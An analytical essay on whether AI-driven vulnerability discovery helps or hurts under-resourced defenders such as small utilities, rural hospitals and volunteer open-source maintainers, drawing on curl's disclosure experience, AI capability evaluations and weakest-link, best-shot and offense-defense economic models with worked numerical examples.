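# Whether AI vulnerability discovery helps or hurts under-resourced defenders

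## What does AI vulnerability discovery change, and who are the under-resourced defenders?

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or equipment that lets someone break its security. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability, and a patch, or fix, is a software change that removes the vulnerability. Until recently, finding vulnerabilities took scarce and expensive human skill. AI systems now find them in bulk by reading a program's source code and running tests against it, and they can often write the exploit too.

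Security specialists disagree about whether AI vulnerability discovery favours attack or defence. Much of the argument assumes a defender like a large technology company, with its own security researchers and a large budget. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, object that few organisations are like this. Under-resourced defenders, such as a town's water utility, a rural hospital or a volunteer who maintains a widely used piece of free software, lack the money or staff to carry out ordinary security work on time. Whether AI discovery leaves them safer depends largely on what happens to a flaw after someone finds it, and on who has to do the work.

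### The life of a vulnerability

curl is a free program that transfers data over the internet. Its code also sits inside a great many other products, including cars and medical devices, and its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has about thirty billion installations. (A maintainer is a person or small team that looks after an open-source program, one whose source code anyone may read and reuse.) In 2026 the project received a report of what Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, called a "rather significant flaw". The maintainers brought their next release forward by a few weeks, to 14 October, to get the fix out.

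Most flaws that a product's maker learns about go through the same stages, from discovery to deployment of a fix. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describes these stages.

Academics, hobbyists, companies and criminals all look for vulnerabilities, and finding one used to require mostly their time. Some software makers helped fund the work by offering bounties for reports. curl stopped offering them in February 2026 after a flood of worthless AI-written submissions, and its disclosure policy now rules out any reward. With AI, whoever runs the model pays for discovery. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, scans participating open-source projects on its own machines, so it pays for the computing in those cases.

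The finder then tells the maker privately, and both keep the flaw secret while the maker prepares a patch, after which they make it public. This is called coordinated disclosure. For example, a private report to curl reaches a handful of trusted people. If a maker does not answer, or if a flaw affects many products at once, a coordinator can step in. In the United States, CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, does this at public expense, and its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* also covers industrial control systems and medical devices.

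The secrecy usually has a limit, by convention 90 days. For flaws Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the limit to 30 days for the more serious ones and 45 for the rest, with a target of seven days for flaws attackers are already using. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a joint guide with American, British, Dutch and Japanese partners, warns that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk, because an attacker may find the same flaw independently. AI makes that more likely. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, lists duplicate reports among his problems, since several people run the same tools over the same code, and attackers can run them too. But a shorter deadline puts pressure on the software's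 maker, who may be a volunteer. Anthropic allows a 14-day extension to makers who are making progress, and commits to agreeing on a sustainable pace before it sends one project a large batch of reports.

Someone then has to check whether the report is true, which takes much of the labour. Stenberg says this takes hours to days for each report. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation gave a figure of two to eight hours in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), and called it "unbudgeted, unallocated time". In November 2026 Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 suspected vulnerabilities in a single email. The maintainers confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, worth fixing but no threat to security, three were not bugs at all, and one proposed a patch that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Stenberg, in *curl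 on OSS-Scanner*, considered the reports high in quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". Occasionally a richer organisation pays for the checking. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, worked with Microsoft to turn thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked reports for six projects.

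The next step is writing the patch, which in curl's case is usually quick once the maintainers have confirmed the flaw. The maintainers of an open-source program bear the cost of the patch themselves, while a commercial manufacturer can recover it from customers. Some flaws never get a patch, perhaps because the manufacturer has dropped the product. The operator, meaning the organisation that runs software or equipment made by others, must then use a workaround, such as changing a setting or putting another security control in front of the weak point. The operator bears the cost of the workaround for as long as the equipment stays in use.

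Publication is how users learn that a patch exists. The maker writes an advisory, and the flaw normally gets a CVE number, its identifier in a shared public catalogue. Other organisations, such as GitHub, then turn the advisory into alerts. Its reviewers check which packages and versions a flaw affects. GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026) shows that private vulnerability reports on the site rose from about 550 a week in January 2026 to more than 3,000 a week for most of May, and that processing times stretched to several weeks for a meaningful share of advisories. Until an alert arrives, an operator who relies on it does not know there is a patch to install.

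Installation is the last stage, and CERT/CC's table of duties gives only the operator a job there. The maintainers write a patch once, but every operator has to test it, find a time when the system can stop, install it and deal with whatever breaks. If the flawed code is part of another product, as curl's is in a medical device, the hospital must first wait for the manufacturer to pass on the fix.

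Before a patch is published, the flaw is a zero-day, a vulnerability with no patch yet. A rich operator has no more to install than a poor one, though it may have better alarms and better separation between its systems. After publication, the flaw becomes an "n-day", a known vulnerability that remains unpatched for anyone who has not installed the fix. Exposure then depends on how quickly each operator installs it, and the patch itself helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to see what changed. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports an argument by the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy that AI agents can now turn such public clues into working exploits, which leaves less time to patch. Anthropic's policy makes some allowance for this by generally withholding full technical details for 30 days after a patch appears, but attackers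 can still see the changed code of an open-source program.

Elze (2026) argues in *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing* that attackers mostly get in through stolen passwords, phishing, exposed systems and known vulnerabilities, rather than through the zero-days that attract most of the publicity. He expects AI to make the state of "patched but not deployed yet" more dangerous. Elze works for a security consultancy and argues from incident reports without giving a count. If he is right, small operators are in more danger in the weeks after a patch is released than in the weeks before.

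### Maintainers and operators

The stages above leave two quite different groups short of resources. Maintainers must check reports and write patches. Operators must install them.

Maintainers mostly lack time. In a survey by the company Tidelift, covered in Help Net Security's *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security*, 60% of maintainers were unpaid hobbyists. Stenberg is better placed than most of them, because after running curl as a hobby for twenty-three years he now works on it full-time, funded by support customers, sponsors and donors. Yet he describes all of curl's key maintainers as strained and overloaded, and since 26 October 2026 the project has handled low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, where more people can help. Stenberg concedes that this gives attackers a slightly longer window at the expense of curl's users. The maintainers' shortage of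 time has therefore slightly increased operators' exposure to attack.

Operators lack staff and often don't control their own equipment. Murphy and Stone describe "trailing-edge organizations" that run old software, have too few security workers and patch slowly. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. The survey covers businesses in general, and businesses with a policy may not follow it, so it gives only a rough idea of how quickly a small utility applies updates.

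AI discovery affects maintainers and operators differently. A maintainer owns the code and can in principle use a good AI report and its suggested patch immediately. An operator mostly runs other people's code and cannot repair it, however many flaws an AI system finds. Helping maintainers fix flaws can even add to operators' work by giving them more patches to install.

### What AI can do now

A successful attack through a new flaw requires finding the flaw and building an exploit for it. Anthropic claimed a leap in both skills when it gave its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026. Two months later, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and reached different conclusions about the two skills.

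The jump in exploit-building was clear. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of them measures of exploit-building, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the index's trend since early 2025, though the uncertainty is wide, from three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports separate tests in which the model also improved significantly on simulated attacks with many steps.

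Epoch AI was less sure about models' skill at finding flaws, partly because no public test remained hard enough to separate the best models. It instead counted serious published vulnerabilities from 21 notable organisations. The count exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had put up to $100 million of model use into the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The clearer gains were fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity, both of which save people time.

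Epoch AI also relied on curl, where Mythos Preview had found a single minor vulnerability, and inferred that earlier AI tools had already caught whatever the new model could. That inference looks weaker now, because curl's October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, and by November its maintainers had confirmed 81 during 2026. Unless nearly all of these flaws were introduced after the earlier scans, those scans missed some in some of the most heavily audited code in the world.

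For small operators, the finding about exploits matters more. In several of the tests in Epoch AI's index, the model gets a description of a known flaw and has to build an attack. An attacker is in much the same position the day after a patch comes out. The best-supported advance is therefore in building attacks from known flaws, which threatens operators who patch late. The tests are a limited guide to this threat because two of the main ones draw largely on web browsers and the Linux operating system, which are very different from a pump controller, and one of those two tests switches off the standard protections.

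Access has since widened. Anthropic announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) that it was opening a model of the same class to general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, and it released successors in November. The reports maintainers receive have also changed. Stenberg wrote in the autumn that invented flaws had practically vanished from curl's inbox since the spring, and that his problem was now "high volume, high quality". Curl's experience may not be typical, however. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) covers a Linux Foundation survey that found low-quality AI submissions still hitting large projects hardest. Someone has to read every report, good or bad. Anthropic said in its first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), its programme to secure important software, that checking, reporting and patching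 had replaced finding flaws as the bottleneck.

### Two meanings of "helps or hurts"

AI vulnerability discovery could hurt a small defender, such as a water utility, in two senses. The utility's own risk could go up, with more or worse break-ins than before, or it could fall further behind organisations that can afford good security.

AI can make under-resourced defenders safer and still leave them further behind better-resourced ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI cuts a small utility's yearly chance of a serious breach from 10% to 8%, and a large bank's from 5% to 1%. Both are safer, but the utility's risk has gone from twice the bank's to eight times the bank's, and the gap has grown from five percentage points to seven.

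Evidence that weak organisations are becoming more exposed to attack is often used to show that they are falling further behind strong ones, and vice versa. Murphy and Stone predict that AI will expose weak organisations to more attackers, more often. In a footnote, they also quote the World Economic Forum, which wrote in 2024 that the distance between the most and least resilient organisations was "widening at an alarming rate". The quotation lends their prediction little support, because it predates the models that now find flaws in bulk, and because a gap can widen when the leaders improve while everyone else stands still.

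The first question matters more to a hospital's patients, because they benefit if break-ins there become rarer, no matter how much safer banks have become. The gap starts to matter to them when attackers compare targets and choose the least protected. The bank's improvement then diverts some attacks to the utility, so the utility's risk in the example rises above 8%.

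## What do weakest-link and best-shot models say about who sets the level of security?

In that example, the bank and the utility affect each other only because attackers choose between them. When organisations run the same software or connect to the same network, one organisation's carelessness or diligence also directly affects the security of the others. The size of that effect depends on how their efforts combine.

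In the weakest-link case, whoever makes the least effort sets the level of protection for everyone. The economist Jack Hirshleifer gave the standard illustration in 1983, which Brooks retells in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. The inhabitants of a low-lying island called Anarchia each build a dike along their own stretch of coast. When the sea rises, it comes in over the lowest dike and floods the whole island. In the best-shot case, everyone gets the protection of the highest effort that anyone makes.

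In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian applied these ideas to computer systems. He asked who does the work when each party considers only its own costs and benefits, and how far the result falls short of what would be best for the whole group.

### How efforts combine

Varian pictures a city behind a wall. If the city's safety depends on the wall's overall strength, every builder's work adds to it, which he calls total effort. If attackers can climb in at the lowest point, safety depends on the builder who did the least, which is the weakest-link case. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, safety depends on the builder who did the most, which is the best-shot case.

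In the model, each of two defenders chooses an effort x, pays c for each unit of it, and receives a value v if the system works. A function F combines the two efforts, and P converts the result into the probability that the system works. Each defender's expected payoff is

P(F(x₁, x₂))v − cx

with its own v, c and x. Under total effort F is the sum x₁ + x₂, under weakest link it is the smaller of the two efforts, and under best shot it is the larger. P rises with F, but by less and less, since the first week of security work does more good than the fiftieth.

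A defender acting alone would add effort until the benefit of one more unit equaled its cost, where vP′(x) = c. That point depends on v and c only through the benefit-cost ratio, v/c. A defender can have a high ratio because it has a lot to lose (high v) or because its effort costs little (low c).

Under total effort, the defender with the higher ratio ends up doing all the work. It raises security to the level it wants, which is already higher than the other defender would have chosen, so the other contributes nothing. Economists call this free riding. Best shot gives much the same result, because a second, smaller effort adds no security.

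In the weakest-link model, by contrast, the defender with the lower ratio sets the level of security. Effort beyond what the other defender puts in is wasted, so each defender matches the other only up to the level it would have chosen alone. The defender with the lower ratio reaches that level first, and the other gains nothing by doing more.

### A large and a small defender

Suppose P(x) = 1 − e^(−x), so each unit of effort removes about 63% of the remaining chance of failure. A defender acting alone then stops adding effort when the chance of failure has fallen to c/v, which gives a reliability of 1 − c/v.

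Suppose a large defender has v = 100 and c = 1, and a small one has v = 10 and c = 2. The small defender has less at stake and pays twice as much per unit of effort, perhaps because it has to hire a contractor. The large defender wants reliability of 0.99, and the small one wants 0.80.

| | Large defender's effort | Small defender's effort | Reliability | Large defender's payoff | Small defender's payoff |
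|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best shot | 4.61 | 0 | 0.99 | 94.4 | 9.9 |
| Weakest link, best equilibrium | 1.61 | 1.61 | 0.80 | 78.4 | 4.8 |
| Weakest link, social optimum | 3.60 | 3.60 | 0.973 | 93.7 | 2.5 |

In the best-shot model, the small defender makes no effort and still gets a security level of 0.99. In the weakest-link model, both defenders get at most 0.80. The large defender would willingly make the effort needed to reach 0.99, but it cuts its effort by almost two-thirds because any more would be wasted.

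Halving the large defender's cost raises best-shot security from 0.99 to 0.995 and leaves weakest-link security at 0.80. Halving the small defender's cost instead raises weakest-link security to 0.90 and leaves best-shot security at 0.99. So cheaper security work improves a weakest-link system only if it becomes cheaper for the party with the weakest security.

Under best shot, the large defender in the example does the work, because it would get 94.4 from doing so and 80 from relying on the small defender's effort. Varian calls it obvious that the defender with the higher ratio does the work, but it need not be obvious when the two ratios are close. If the weaker defender has already provided decent security, the stronger one would have to do the whole job itself to gain a little more, and it may prefer to rely on the security already in place.

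### Why weakest link has many equilibria

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which nobody gains by changing their own choice alone. The 0.80 in the table is the reliability at the best of many equilibria. If both defenders make an effort of 1, neither gains by doing more, because the extra would be wasted, or by doing less, because that would lower its own reliability too. Any matched level of effort from 0 to 1.61 is likewise an equilibrium, so reliability could settle anywhere from 0 to 0.80.

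Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a correction to a faulty diagram in his original article, selects the best equilibrium in the range. Both parties prefer it, so it seems the natural outcome. Varian gives a further reason to expect it. If one defender moves first and the second can see its choice, the first knows that the second will match it up to the second's own limit, so only the best equilibrium remains.

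Laboratory results support this for pairs and contradict it for large groups. Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* collects experiments in which players choose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to each other, and each player's earnings depend on their own choice and the lowest choice in the group. In the version Weber used, each player earned 90 cents if all chose 7 and 30 cents if all chose 1, but anyone who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 lost 30 cents. By the fifth round, 86% of 37 pairs had reached the best outcome, compared with 18% of groups of three. In all seven groups of 14 to 16 people, at least one player was choosing 1.

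Weber then showed that large groups can do better if they start small. He began with two players and added others a few at a time until there were twelve. Several groups kept a higher level of effort, in some cases the highest possible, when the newcomers had seen the earlier results. Groups whose newcomers had not seen them fell to the lowest level, as did every group that started with twelve.

The players were students playing for small sums, and real organisations can talk to each other, although Weber notes that large groups struggle to coordinate even when they can talk. His players also had the same costs and rewards, so everyone could equally afford the best outcome. A sector with thousands of utilities of very different means has a harder problem, so the 0.80 in the example is best read as an upper limit.

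### What would be best for everyone together

A planner who cared about both defenders would add up their benefits. Under total effort or best shot, the planner would assign all the work to whichever defender could do it at the lowest cost, and stop when the combined gain from more work no longer exceeded that cost. In the example, this gives a reliability of 0.991, barely above the 0.990 that the large defender provides anyway.

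However, Varian points out that the wrong party may be doing the work, because a high ratio can come from a large stake rather than low costs. For example, the maintainer of a free program might be able to fix a flaw for far less than a bank that relies on the program could. But if the bank has so much more to lose that its ratio is higher, the bank does the work in the model.

Under weakest link, the planner has to make both defenders work equally hard, which costs 3 per unit of effort instead of 1. The best level is therefore lower, at 1 − 3/110, or about 0.973, but still far above 0.80. The small defender will not reach that level by itself, because it would have to more than double its effort and its payoff would drop from 4.8 to 2.5. The large defender's payoff would rise from 78.4 to 93.7. That gain is about seven times the small defender's loss, so the large defender could pay the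 small one to do more and both would be better off.

In the example, weakest link falls much further short of the ideal than best shot does. This seems to contradict a well-known result about free riding. In theory, there should be the least free riding under weakest link, where shirkers hurt themselves, and the most under best shot. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this with players who moved in turn, and the results strongly confirmed it.

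The small defender does exactly as much as its own stake justifies, so it isn't free riding, but it ignores the 100 that the large defender stands to lose. This is an externality, a harm that falls on someone other than the decision-maker. Under weakest link, the problem disappears when the defenders are equal. Two defenders with v = 100 and c = 1 would reach 0.99, and no planner could improve on that. Under best shot, the same two would stop at 0.99 when 0.995 would be best. Weakest link leads to such a poor outcome here because the defenders are unequal, as organisations that have to defend themselves normally are.

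### Why larger groups are less reliable

The same reasoning explains why growth tends to make total-effort systems more reliable and weakest-link systems less reliable. Varian takes a group whose members all value the system equally but have different costs. Reliability depends on the lowest cost in the group under total effort and on the highest under weakest link. A new member may have the lowest cost so far, which raises reliability under total effort, or the highest, which lowers it under weakest link.

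The ideal level for a weakest-link group depends on the average cost, so one high-cost member barely changes it. If a hundred defenders each have v = 1 and c = 0.01, their best equilibrium has a reliability of 0.99, which is also the ideal. If one member's cost then rises tenfold, to 0.1, the ideal slips to 0.989, but the best reliability the group can reach in equilibrium falls to 0.90, making the whole system ten times as likely to fail.

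Varian finds that group size does not affect the best equilibrium when every member has the same costs. Judging by Weber's experiments, a large group would probably not reach that equilibrium.

### Backups instead of protection

In the models so far, a defender chooses only how much effort to put into keeping attackers out. *Secure or Insure?* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang) adds another option called self-insurance, which means anything that makes a successful attack less damaging, such as keeping good backups. It doesn't involve buying a policy from an insurer. One organisation's patching can also help protect others, whereas backups help only the organisation that keeps them and work whatever anyone else does.

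Under weakest link this makes protection fragile. Suppose each organisation expects to lose 10 to attacks if it does nothing, full protection costs 4, and full backups cost 6. If everyone protects fully, protection is the better buy. But its value depends on the least protected member, and once that member drops below two-thirds of full protection, everyone else does better to stop protecting and rely on backups. (The general threshold is the expected loss minus the cost of backups, divided by the expected loss minus the cost of protection.)

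Grossklags and his colleagues write that even "the slightest rumor" of one defector can bring down a large group. With the same numbers, suppose each of the other members has a 1% chance of leaving itself wholly unprotected. Protection is then worthwhile only while the chance that at least one of them does so stays below 20%. That chance is just under 20% with 22 other members and over 20% with 23.

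Full protection is even harder to achieve when organisations face unequal costs. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) shows that if backups are cheaper than protection for even one member of a group, the whole group can't reach full protection. Under-resourced defenders are likely to be such members. A clinic whose scanner no longer gets patches from the manufacturer can't protect the scanner at a reasonable price, but it can keep copies of its files and a supply of paper forms. This is a sensible decision for the clinic, but it doesn't protect the hospital network the clinic connects to.

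In the best-shot model, outcomes are better when the players are unequal. Identical players who all react at once never reach a stable outcome, because each stops protecting as soon as somebody else starts. If one player has much larger losses or much lower costs than the rest, it can protect everyone while the others free ride, as the large defender does in the example above.

Self-insurance therefore lets a small defender limit its own losses without depending on its neighbours, but only for some kinds of harm. For example, a backup can restore deleted files but can't undo the theft of patient records.

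Real people may not reason as these models assume. *Predicted and Observed User Behavior in the Weakest-Link Security Game* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) reports a pilot experiment in which students used two sliders to set their levels of protection and insurance over 150 short rounds. Nobody told them how many others were playing or how the game worked, which is roughly the position of a small organisation deciding what to spend. None of the three games settled into a predicted equilibrium. One pair kept paying for both high protection and high insurance long after most attacks had stopped getting through. With only seven players in all, the experiment proves little, but it is a reason to treat these equilibria more as descriptions of incentives than as forecasts.

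### Where weakest link fits

The saying that a system is only as strong as its weakest link doesn't apply to many small defenders, though security people often treat it as always true. If an attacker shuts down a rural water utility that has no connection to anyone else, only the utility's own customers lose their water. There is no shared F in this case. Each organisation gets the reliability it pays for, which in the example is 0.99 for the large defender and 0.80 for the small one.

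The small defender's 0.80 matches its figure in the best weakest-link equilibrium. Sharing a weakest-link system with a stronger partner therefore does not harm the small defender, and benefits it only if the partner helps. Only the large defender loses from the connection. In the best-shot case, the small defender's figure rises from 0.80 to 0.99 because of another defender's work.

The weakest-link model applies only when an attacker can get from one organisation to another. The pilot study gives the example of a worm that infects one unpatched machine, from which an intruder can attack the rest of the network without meeting further defences. *Are Security Experts Useful?*, by Johnson, Grossklags and colleagues, applies the model to a network that reaches the internet through several guarded machines, where an intruder needs to compromise only one of them. A shared supplier can also provide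 a path. For example, two utilities that exchange no data may let the same contractor log in to their pump controllers. An intruder who steals the contractor's passwords from the less careful utility can then use them at the other.

Even where a path exists, the stronger party may be able to close it. Brooks objects to the island story on the grounds that an islander can build a dike all the way round his own land, including the side that faces his neighbour. On a square island split in half between two people, that takes three lengths of dike instead of two, so he pays 50% more and no longer depends on anyone. The computing equivalent is to cut off a supplier's access or isolate it from everything important.

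In the two-defender example, the large defender gains a lot by separating from the small one. If separation raised its cost per unit of effort from 1 to 1.5, it would have a reliability of 0.985 and a payoff of about 92, compared with 78 if it stayed connected. Even if its cost per unit rose to 5, it would do better than if it stayed connected. The small defender's reliability would stay at 0.80, and the large defender would no longer have a selfish reason to help it. The weakest-link model therefore applies only where the parties can't do without the connection, as when a hospital needs results from an outside laboratory, or where separation is very expensive.

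The computer scientist Jaap-Henk Hoepman makes a different argument against the slogan in *The Weakest Link Fallacy*. He argues that engineers don't build secure systems as chains, just as they don't build aircraft that crash when one engine fails. A house has locks and a burglar alarm. A company has a firewall, software that detects intruders who get past it, and antivirus programs on each computer. An attacker has to get through all of them. Hoepman prefers to compare security to a wall that attackers shoot holes in, where a single hole is sometimes big enough to crawl through but usually isn't.

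He is right about "properly designed" systems, and he limits his claim to those. But extra layers cost money and need people to look after them. An organisation that can't find the staff to install updates probably has nobody watching an intrusion alarm at night either. The objection therefore holds better for large organisations exposed to their small partners' failures than for the small organisations themselves.

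Layers also put many real systems between the pure cases. Hirshleifer allowed for this by ranking contributions from smallest to largest and giving each a weight. The result is total effort if every weight is 1, and weakest link if the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the rest have zero. In *Transnational public goods*, Arce and Sandler (2001) call cases "weaker-link" when the smallest contribution counts most but others also count, and "better-shot" when the same is true of the largest.

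Small departures from the pure case can matter a lot. Suppose that in the two-defender example the small defender's effort has a weight of 1 and the large defender's has a weight of 0.1, perhaps because the large one can only monitor its partner's connection from outside. The large defender then finds it worthwhile to do all the work, the small one stops contributing, and reliability is 0.90 instead of 0.80. This happens whenever the large defender's weight is above 0.05. With partners this unequal, the weakest one sets the level of security only if the strongest can do almost nothing to compensate.

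### Where best shot fits

The best-shot model suits systems with redundant parts. Grossklags and his colleagues mention internet routes, since an attacker who wants to disconnect two points has to block every route between them. They also show how a system can change from one model to another. A connection between two computers is a weakest-link system while either computer is easy to break into. Once both are secure, the attacker has to target the routes between them, and the connection becomes a best-shot system.

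Writing a patch is also a best-shot task, since one good patch for a flaw in curl is enough for everyone who uses curl. Searching for flaws is closer to total effort because different searchers may find different flaws, although curl's duplicate reports show that they also find many of the same ones. Installing a patch protects the operator who installs it, and becomes a weakest-link problem only if that operator is connected to others.

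In the best-shot model, security depends on the strongest party acting, and a capable party may have reasons not to. Johnson and his colleagues studied groups that mix experts, who consider what others will do, with naive members, who protect themselves whenever their own possible loss exceeds the cost. No member knows how much the others stand to lose. In the best-shot game, an expert in a group with even one naive member never protects, because the naive member may well do so, and that chance lowers the expert's expected loss from doing nothing below the cost of protection. Every expert reasons the same way, so adding experts can leave the system less secure. Large companies that all depend on the same free program could easily end up in this situation, with each assuming that another has checked the code.

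Varian's model leaves out budgets, which matter a great deal for small defenders. He treats differences in income as secondary, so his defenders stop working on security when it is no longer worth the cost, never because they have run out of money. A rural hospital may value security highly and still be unable to pay for it this year. One can approximate this by giving the hospital a very high c, as the example does in a milder way, but the approximation fails once the hospital reaches its spending limit. At that point, the hospital might not respond at all to a higher v, such as a bigger penalty for being breached, because it is already spending everything it has.

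## What do the models predict when finding vulnerabilities becomes cheap?

AI has made finding vulnerabilities cheap, but a hospital that has hit its spending limit probably never paid anyone to look for them. It spends its money on work such as installing patches. Whether cheap discovery makes the hospital safer therefore depends on which stages of a vulnerability's life cycle get cheaper and who does the work at the other stages.

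### Which stages get cheaper

Finding any single flaw in shared software is a best-shot problem, meaning that one finder who reports the flaw helps everyone who uses the program. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, the security specialist Schneier imagines defensive AI systems that share their findings, so that a discovery by one quickly reaches every user of the affected software. Cheap discovery affects the later stages differently.

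| Stage | Who does the work | Model | Effect of cheap discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | Anyone with access to a capable AI model | Best shot for each flaw | Cost falls |
| Checking the report and writing the patch | Maintainer or manufacturer | Best shot | More reports to handle, with some help from AI |
| Installing the patch | Every operator | Own effort, or weakest link between connected operators | More patches to install |

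*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) uses a more detailed cost model that separates generating a candidate flaw from validating it, showing its impact, packaging a fix and getting a maintainer to assess it. When only generating candidates becomes cheap, more of them wait for the other steps.

In the two-defender example, making security work cheaper raised weakest-link security only when the weaker defender's costs fell. AI discovery mostly cuts costs for AI companies, large software makers and attackers. A small operator gets the patches from defenders' searches for free, but they protect it only once installed, and installing them costs as much as before.

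### When attackers and defenders both search harder

Strategists call the ease of attack relative to defence the "offense-defense balance". Murphy and Stone credit *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) with applying the idea to cybersecurity and examining what happens when both sides invest more. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, equal growth in investment favours attackers at first and defenders later.

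The model counts zero-days. A program contains N flaws. Attackers put in effort A and defenders effort D, in units that each find one flaw on average. The attackers' expected number of zero-days is

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first factor is the number of flaws the attackers find, and the rest is the share of flaws the defenders have missed.

The pattern is easier to see with shares. Suppose a program has m flaws and each side finds a share s of them. Attackers find m·s flaws. Defenders have missed a share 1 − s of those, which leaves the attackers with

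m·s(1 − s)

usable flaws. With m = 1,000, attackers have 9.9 usable flaws when s is 1%, 250 when it is 50%, and 9.9 again when it is 99%.

At 1%, the defenders' search removes only one in a hundred of the attackers' finds. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers are unlikely to have found the same flaws as defenders, so finding and fixing flaws takes few of them away from attackers. His argument holds in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model at low levels of effort, but not at high levels, where defenders find most of the flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a border wall. Attackers can go around a wall that covers half the border, so a wall along the whole border is far more than twice as useful.

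In the model, the two sides search independently, nobody introduces new flaws, and finds grow in proportion to effort until no flaws are left. The independence assumption is doubtful when both sides use similar AI tools. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that more overlap between the two sides' finds favours defenders, so they call the short-term effect of automated discovery ambiguous. If the correlation between the two sides' finds is ρ, the number of usable flaws becomes m·s(1 − s)(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 halves the peak from 250 to 125. Duplicate reports to curl suggest substantial overlap, though only among people who report what they find.

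Even if each side finds 99% of the flaws, attackers still have about ten zero-days. Each side would have to find about 99.99% for the attackers' chance of having any to fall below 10%. So if an attacker needs only one zero-day, defenders gain the advantage only once both sides have found nearly all the flaws.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also treat everyone with an interest in fixing a program as a single defender. This assumption fits curl or a web browser, because small operators benefit when large companies search the code for flaws. It fits a little-used pump controller less well, because few defenders will examine its code. If attackers find half of the controller's flaws and defenders find 5%, attackers can use 95% of what they find.

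### When an operator installs only some of the patches

Defenders' later advantage depends on a condition that Garfinkel and Dafoe call "local defense superiority". In their model, attackers cannot exploit a flaw that defenders have also found. For an individual operator, that is true only after the patch is installed.

The model extends easily to an operator that installs a share q of patches. What follows is an illustration and not part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's paper. It keeps the independent searches and the fixed stock of flaws, and assumes that the maker patches every flaw defenders find and that the operator's choice of patches has nothing to do with what attackers know. Of the m·s flaws the attackers find, the defenders have found a share s, and the operator has fixed a share q of those. The attackers are left with

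m·s(1 − qs)

usable flaws. For m = 1,000, this gives:

| Share each side finds | Operator installs every patch | Operator installs 90% | Operator installs 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 50% | 250 | 275 | 400 |
| 99% | 9.9 | 108 | 598 |

Exposure peaks when s = 1/(2q). If q is below one half, the peak would require s to exceed 100%, so exposure never falls. The operator that installs 40% of patches therefore becomes more exposed with every improvement in discovery, even though defenders improve as fast as attackers.

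An operator can also pass the peak and still end up with more usable flaws than it started with. The operator that installs 90% of patches ends with 108, about eleven times its starting number. It would have to install 99% of patches to get back to about ten when both sides find every flaw.

The three operators start out almost equally exposed, because defenders find few flaws and so there are few patches to install. By the end, the operator that installs 40% of patches is sixty times as exposed as the one that installs them all. Vulnerability discovery can therefore widen the gap between strong and weak operators even if neither changes its behaviour.

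This version is too kind to slow operators in one respect, because it lets attackers use only the flaws they found themselves. Attackers can also learn about a flaw from its patch. Suppose, at the other extreme, that they can turn every patch into an exploit. If attackers find a share a by themselves and defenders find a share d, the usable flaws are those only the attackers found plus those the defenders published and the operator hasn't fixed:

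m[a(1 − d) + d(1 − q)]

Publishing one more flaw then helps the operator only if attackers are more likely to find it themselves than the operator is to leave it unpatched. Suppose attackers find 10% of the 1,000 flaws, and the share that defenders find and publish rises from 10% to 75%, perhaps because an AI company gave them early access to a new model. The number of flaws attackers can use falls from 90 to 25 for an operator that installs every patch, stays at 100 for one that installs 90% of them, and rises from 150 to 475 for one that installs 40%.

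The one-half threshold also disappears under this assumption. If both sides again find the same share, the exposure of the operator that installs 40% peaks at 640 when that share is 80%, then falls to 600 when it reaches 100%. In both versions, once both sides have found every flaw, the operator still has m(1 − q) usable flaws, and only more installation can lower that number.

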